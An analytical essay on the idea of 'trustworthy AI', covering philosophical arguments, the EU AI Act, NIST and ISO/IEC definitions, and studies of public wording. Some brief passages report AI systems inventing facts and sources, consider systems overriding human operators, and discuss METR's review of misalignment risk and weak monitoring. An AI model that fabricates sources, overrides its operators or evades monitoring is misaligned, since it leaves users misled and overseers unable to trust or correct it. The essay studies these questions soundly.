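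Ferrario expects this complaint and replies that nobody has shown that standards from human relationships apply to machines. That may be so, but Ryan can accept every measurement and call the quantity "unmonitored reliance". Relying on a machine without monitoring it doesn't make the machine capable of betrayal or answerable for its mistakes. Ferrario has identified a real difference between checked and unchecked reliance, but calling the unchecked kind "trust" doesn't answer Ryan's argument.

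### Reliable but unsafe

Pritchard (2026) takes the strictest view in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, which considers systems such as chatbots as sources of information. He distinguishes interpersonal trust from "object trust", such as a skydiver's trust in a parachute, and argues that generative AI deserves neither.

Pritchard proposes, as a minimal condition for interpersonal trust, that a trustworthy informant must present information they believe to be true. He borrows an example from Jennifer Lackey in which a creationist whose job is to teach evolution does it well. Her pupils can and should rely on what she says, but he thinks they would feel betrayed if they learned that she believed none of it. He argues that generative AI cannot meet the condition because it imitates human thought without understanding the language it produces and so, like a thermometer, has no beliefs about the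 information it provides.

Pritchard's argument depends on the claim that these AI systems understand nothing, which he defends briefly while acknowledging that some researchers disagree. It does not depend on whether the systems have feelings or moral responsibility, so someone could reject Ryan's premises and still accept it.

His argument about object trust depends on the difference between reliability and safety. He calls a source reliable if it is very probably accurate, and an outcome safe if it could not easily have failed to occur. He imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. The parachute is reliable but unsafe, and he concludes that nobody should trust it.

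The parachute example is not ideal, because a one-in-a-hundred chance of death would put most people off whatever the parachute's design. Pritchard's lottery example separates the two ideas better. Someone who concludes from the odds alone that a ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but they do not *know* that it has lost, because it would have won if a few balls had fallen differently. They would know if they had read the result in a respected newspaper.

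Pritchard holds that generative AI is unsafe in this way. It usually gives accurate answers, but it also invents facts and sources, and usually withdraws them at once when a user objects. He takes this as a sign of what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference", a lack of concern for whether the answer is true. One could object that safety may vary with the question. A model that could easily invent an obscure reference might be in no danger of getting the capital of France wrong. Pritchard could reply that errors occur where users don't expect them, so a user often cannot tell which kind of question she has asked.

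The skin-cancer classifier is not a generative system, so it falls outside Pritchard's thesis, but his test of safety applies to any object that people rely on. He notes that generative AI can describe one image correctly and fail on another that looks identical to people. If an invisible change in a photograph would reverse the classifier's diagnosis, then even a correct diagnosis is unsafe. A doctor who examines the lesion herself and orders a biopsy when in doubt provides a backup, much like a reserve parachute. Pritchard accepts that people can gain knowledge using generative AI if they have independent support for its output.

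Pritchard's view complicates Ryan's advice to say "reliable AI". Pritchard grants that generative AI is statistically reliable but denies that anyone should rely on it alone. If he is right, a company could truthfully call its chatbot reliable and still encourage people to depend on it too much. Ryan could define "reliable" more strictly to include safety, but the word would then need as much explaining as "trustworthy".

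### Whether AI systems have motives

Ryan and Pepijn Al wrote about narrow AI, and Zanotti and colleagues assume that current systems have no motives. This assumption is easy to accept for the skin-cancer classifier but more open to challenge for general models, whose developers now describe them in moral terms. OpenAI, for example, refers to honesty and care in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave.

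One argument for taking such words literally is that people judge motives largely by behaviour. If a model consistently protected a user's interests, even in unfamiliar situations and when doing so made its task harder, "care" might be the simplest description of its behaviour. Unlike the classifier, a general model can also react to information about dependence. If a doctor asks one about a photograph and adds that the patient will not see a specialist for six months, the model may answer more cautiously. Engineers could train models to do this. Pepijn Al's comparison with a car then looks weaker.

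However, a document about how a company wants its models to behave is not evidence that the models have the motives it describes, just as a staff handbook does not prove that the staff are kind. Pritchard's point about imitation also applies, because human writing contains many examples of people responding carefully when told that much is at stake, and a model trained on that writing could reproduce the pattern without caring about anyone's welfare. A disposition that came from training can still be real, since people also learn to care through their upbringing. But caring words are weak evidence of it, because the training would produce them whether or not the model cared.

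How much this matters depends on what kind of motive trust requires. If a motive is a stable disposition to act for someone's benefit, researchers can test for it, and some general models might have it. That could be enough for the responsiveness in Pepijn Al's account. Ryan's affective premise also requires feelings, and behaviour alone may not show whether a model has any. Even if a model did have feelings, his premise about responsibility would still apply. A young child can care deeply about a parent without being a full moral agent, and a model that cared about patients would not be to blame for a missed melanoma just because it cared.

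## "Trustworthy AI" in laws and standards, 2020 to 2026

Ryan's advice to drop the phrase "trustworthy AI" had no visible effect on European legislators. The opening sentence of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists the uptake of "human centric and trustworthy" AI among the law's aims. That sentence is in the recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, but Article 1, which is binding, repeats the wording. Other recitals refer to AI that is "trustworthy and safe" and to "secure, trustworthy and ethical AI". If the drafters chose each adjective with care, "trustworthy" must mean something more than safe, secure and ethical.

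Article 3 of the EU AI Act, in the July 2026 version that Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces, defines seventy terms, but neither "trust" nor "trustworthy" is among them. Recital 27 refers to the expert group's seven requirements as non-binding. The Act comes closest to an explanation in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 64*, under which high-risk systems must meet requirements "to ensure a high level of trustworthiness". This wording implies that trustworthiness comes in degrees and that complying with the law produces it.

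The requirements are fairly concrete. For instance, the data used to train and test a skin-cancer classifier should represent the people on whom doctors will use it, and the instructions should state how accurate it is. If police use certain systems to identify someone from biometric data, two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it, a rule that makes sense only if officers should not accept the system's output unchecked.

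### Who has to answer

The Act's articles give little support to Ryan's fear that calling machines trustworthy would divert responsibility from the people behind them. *Article 16* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists twelve duties for the provider, meaning whoever develops a high-risk system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The provider must put its name and address on the product, correct faults and show the authorities on request that the system complies. Recital 79 makes the provider responsible even if someone else designed the system. The Act also places duties on deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their work.

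If a company changes the purpose of someone else's system so that it becomes high-risk, that company takes over the provider's role and responsibilities. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the maximum fine for most breaches as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and people affected by a system can complain to an authority. The Act holds people and organisations responsible rather than machines, so it differs from what Ryan wanted only in its vocabulary.

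A sceptic can accept that the EU AI Act imposes firm duties and still object to the word "trustworthy". Legislators could delete the word from the Act without relieving anyone of a duty, including those in Article 16. The Act therefore shows that the word can coexist with such duties, but not that it is harmless. Most people will meet the phrase "trustworthy AI" in advertisements and press releases that do not set out what Article 16 requires.

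The Act's timetable also supports the sceptic's case. Providers' duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, a year later. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the July 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, citing late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Its first recital repeats the phrase "human-centric and trustworthy AI". The law also tightened the Act by banning AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent. But the EU is promoting trustworthy AI while most of the duties that would make high-risk AI "trustworthy" in its own sense do not yet apply.

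Compliance may not be enough to justify trust, even when the duties apply. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* describes a health insurer that uses a system's estimates of people's risk of future illness to raise premiums or refuse cover. If independent agencies certified that the system met every requirement on the list, customers would still have reason to be wary, because the insurer profits if the estimates are too high. The reply that people should distrust the company rather than the system works better here than it did for the patient with dark skin, because customers know who would profit from a wrong estimate.

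### Seven characteristics and one definition

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. In it, trustworthy AI has seven characteristics:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

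NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, and accountability and transparency as relevant to all of them. It warns that the characteristics can conflict, and that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". A companion document on generative AI, published in July 2024, links twelve risks to the same characteristics.

If NIST had taken Ryan's advice and written "reliable AI" throughout, the meaning would have depended on what the AI was required to do. The framework borrows its definition of reliability from an international standard, under which an item is reliable if it can perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. If the requirements cover only the task, NIST would have to ask for privacy and fairness separately, as would the European expert group. If they also include privacy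 and fairness, "reliable" is as vague as "trustworthy". NIST could also drop the collective name and list the seven characteristics each time, which would be tedious but clear.

The contents of such a list depend on who writes it. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to revise the framework and remove its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A government can change what "trustworthy AI" officially requires without any AI system changing. It can do the same with any technical term, but the public is more likely to notice when "privacy-enhanced" is removed from a list than when the meaning of "trustworthy" changes.

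Since a 2020 technical report on AI, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) have defined trustworthiness in their standards as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Under their 2022 vocabulary, ISO/IEC TS 5723, the term can apply to products, services, technology and data as well as organisations, so a bridge or a spreadsheet could be trustworthy in this sense.

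Using a term defined in this way does not seem to be a category error. Calling a number green is the standard example of one, but physicists can call some quarks green because they have given the word a technical meaning unrelated to colour. Likewise, Ryan's argument does not apply to an engineer who calls a system trustworthy in the ISO/IEC sense. The engineer is making no claim about the system's goodwill, and may well be right.

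Someone who reasons that a system is trustworthy because it verifiably meets expectations, and that people should therefore trust it as they trust a doctor, is equivocating. The fault is in the argument rather than the definition, because the word changes meaning partway through. Physicists also give "colour" a technical meaning when they describe quarks, but they do not ask the public to act on it. Recital 6 of the AI Act, by contrast, refers to "the need to build trust", and one aim of promoting trustworthy AI is to get more people to use AI. The Act is more open to this equivocation than the ISO/IEC standards, since it uses the word for a similar purpose and never defines it.

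A weakness of the definition is that it does not specify which stakeholders count. The insurer expects the scoring system to protect its margins, while the customer expects a fair price, and it may be impossible to satisfy both.

### What the critics object to

In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, first published in 2023, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the EU conflated trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk in the draft Act. Under the draft, a system counts as trustworthy if its remaining risks are acceptable, and the drafters expected trust to follow. After reviewing research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, Laux and colleagues conclude that this is too simple. People differ in what leads them to trust, and their trust may not match how trustworthy a system is.

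The objection also applies to the final Act. Article 9 still requires providers to reduce the remaining risk of a high-risk system until it is "judged to be acceptable", and the provider makes that judgement first. Recital 64 lists mitigating risk and ensuring trustworthiness as two aims, but the same requirements are supposed to achieve both. The EU's approach could be defended on the grounds that regulators can control risk but not people's feelings. That is a good reason to regulate risk, but it also suggests calling the result "acceptably safe" rather than "trustworthy". Laux has since proposed what Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems*, describes as "institutionalized distrust", in which the rules include checks because people and machines are both expected to fail sometimes.

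The word "trustworthy" was overloaded well before the Act. In *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, Reinhardt (2022) collected roughly 100 of the guidelines that governments, companies and research bodies had been publishing for years, and found that no principle was linked to trustworthiness in all of them. Together, the guidelines tied it to transparency, robustness, privacy, environmental well-being and, in one case, women's economic empowerment. She concludes that the word is becoming an umbrella term for everything people consider good, and that researchers cannot turn such a term into something they can build or measure. The guidelines also rarely discuss what to do when these goods conflict, as transparency and privacy can.

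Reinhardt also notes that, on one influential account, people need trust where they lack information. If so, the transparency that most guidelines recommend for building trust would reduce the need for it. This bears on the ISO/IEC definition, because people would hardly need to trust a system that met expectations in a fully verifiable way. Bryson reached a similar conclusion from the engineering side. Reinhardt would still keep the word, but she wants the guidelines to draw on work by philosophers and social scientists who have studied trust, which may be optimistic because those philosophers agree on so little.

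Ophelia Deroy argued in 2023 that an expert committee advising the public should be held to a stricter standard when it calls AI "trustworthy" than a company, which may use loose language to sell a product. Neuroscientists similarly object when abortion laws refer loosely to "fetal pain". Deroy considers several excuses for using the word. One is that AI has human-like qualities, or soon will, but Deroy answers that experts do not agree on this, so an official body should not imply it. Another is that ordinary people already think of AI as human-like, so officials may as well use familiar categories, as they do when they leave alcohol out of talk about "drugs". But the evidence on what people think is mixed. They readily explain a robot's behaviour by its intentions, yet in experiments they reciprocate less with an AI than with a human stranger, and stop cooperating once they learn that a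 partner is a bot.

This seems the strongest of the three criticisms, because it still applies even if "trustworthy" is a technical term. A committee that means "meets these seven requirements" can say so. It chose a word with a second, warmer meaning over a duller one, and needs a reason for that choice. Deroy's case is weaker if the warmer meaning doesn't affect anyone, which experiments could test.

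Two papers from 2026 try to accommodate the term "trustworthy AI". One of them, *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, 2026), accepts that in law an instrument cannot possess trust, and that one philosophical tradition reserves trust for relations between humans. Because the terminology is already established, the paper extends it to artefacts by analogy. It reads the AI Act as attributing trustworthiness to a network in which people still play a fundamental part, and never to the artefact alone. This reading fits the Act's duties well, since they fall on providers, deployers, importers and distributors, but it fits the wording less well, because Article 1 applies "trustworthy" to "artificial intelligence". Ryan could accept nearly all of this reading and still attribute the trustworthiness to the people in the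 network.

*The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which came out of discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University, attributes the lack of a definition to four conflicting worldviews. One camp sees trust as something to measure, another as a social contract, a third as a question of power, and a fourth as something people check in everyday use. The paper treats trust as a "boundary object", meaning that different groups can share the idea while understanding it differently. That may explain why the phrase "trustworthy AI" has succeeded in politics. This flexibility is a bigger problem in a statute, because a court may eventually have to decide what "trustworthy" means.

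In contrast to Ryan, Maggetti speaks of AI systems trusting and distrusting people. He means only that systems give some human inputs more weight than others, without any feelings. He thinks this matters for regulation because a system that could override a mistaken operator might prevent a disaster or cause one. The problem is real, but "gives little weight to the operator's input" describes it without implying that the system feels suspicion.

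### Whether the wording changes anything

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, described the same automated decision systems to lay people under different names. In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, the name affected how complex people thought a system was and how much they trusted it.

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), by Inie, Druga and colleagues, reports a study in which 954 people read descriptions of fictitious AI products, written either in human terms or in plain technical ones. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human terms. The kind of product affected trust more than the wording did. This counts somewhat against Ryan's worry that human vocabulary misleads people, although the participants only reported their trust and did not have to rely on any of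 the products.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) came closest to the official use of the word "trustworthy" in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*. They surveyed 302 people and found that a certification label raised both trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. But people also learn from a label that someone has audited the system, which is a good reason to think better of it. The study cannot separate the effect of the audit from that of the word "trustworthy".

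To test whether the word "trustworthy" misleads the public, researchers would need to give people the same system with the same audit, call it "trustworthy" for half of them and "reliable" for the rest, and measure how often each group follows its wrong answers and whom they blame for the damage. None of these three studies did that, so the claim that the word misleads people and the claim that it is harmless are both still mostly guesses.

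### Evidence in place of trust

An assessor can also avoid the word "trustworthy" and ask what evidence supports relying on a system. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, did roughly this in October 2026, when it reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because safeguards or training had made them safe. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

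METR's reason depends on the difference between relying on a system's limits, which means it can't do a certain harm, and relying on its dispositions, which means it could do the harm but won't. A family may feel safe with a small dog because it is too weak to hurt anyone or because it is gentle, and a year without incident is consistent with either. Only the second reason would still apply to a much larger dog with the same temperament. Relying on limits requires tests of what a model can do, and it has to end when the next model can do more. Relying on dispositions requires evidence of how a model behaves when it has both the ability and the opportunity to do harm, which is much harder to get. METR was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

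Neither kind of reliance is trust in Ryan's sense. But the second is what Simion and Kelp call trustworthiness, which they define as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and METR's review gives little reason to ascribe it to these models. Calling the models "reliable" would fit their record but obscure the reason for it. A regulator would learn more, including when to reassess the models, from a plainer statement such as "not yet capable of this harm, as far as current tests show" than from "reliable" or "trustworthy".

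The public cannot check all of the evidence. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the published version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public material suggested. Readers who have not seen them depend on METR to have judged them competently and reported its view honestly. This dependence can properly be called trust because METR consists of people who can be held responsible for a careless or dishonest review.
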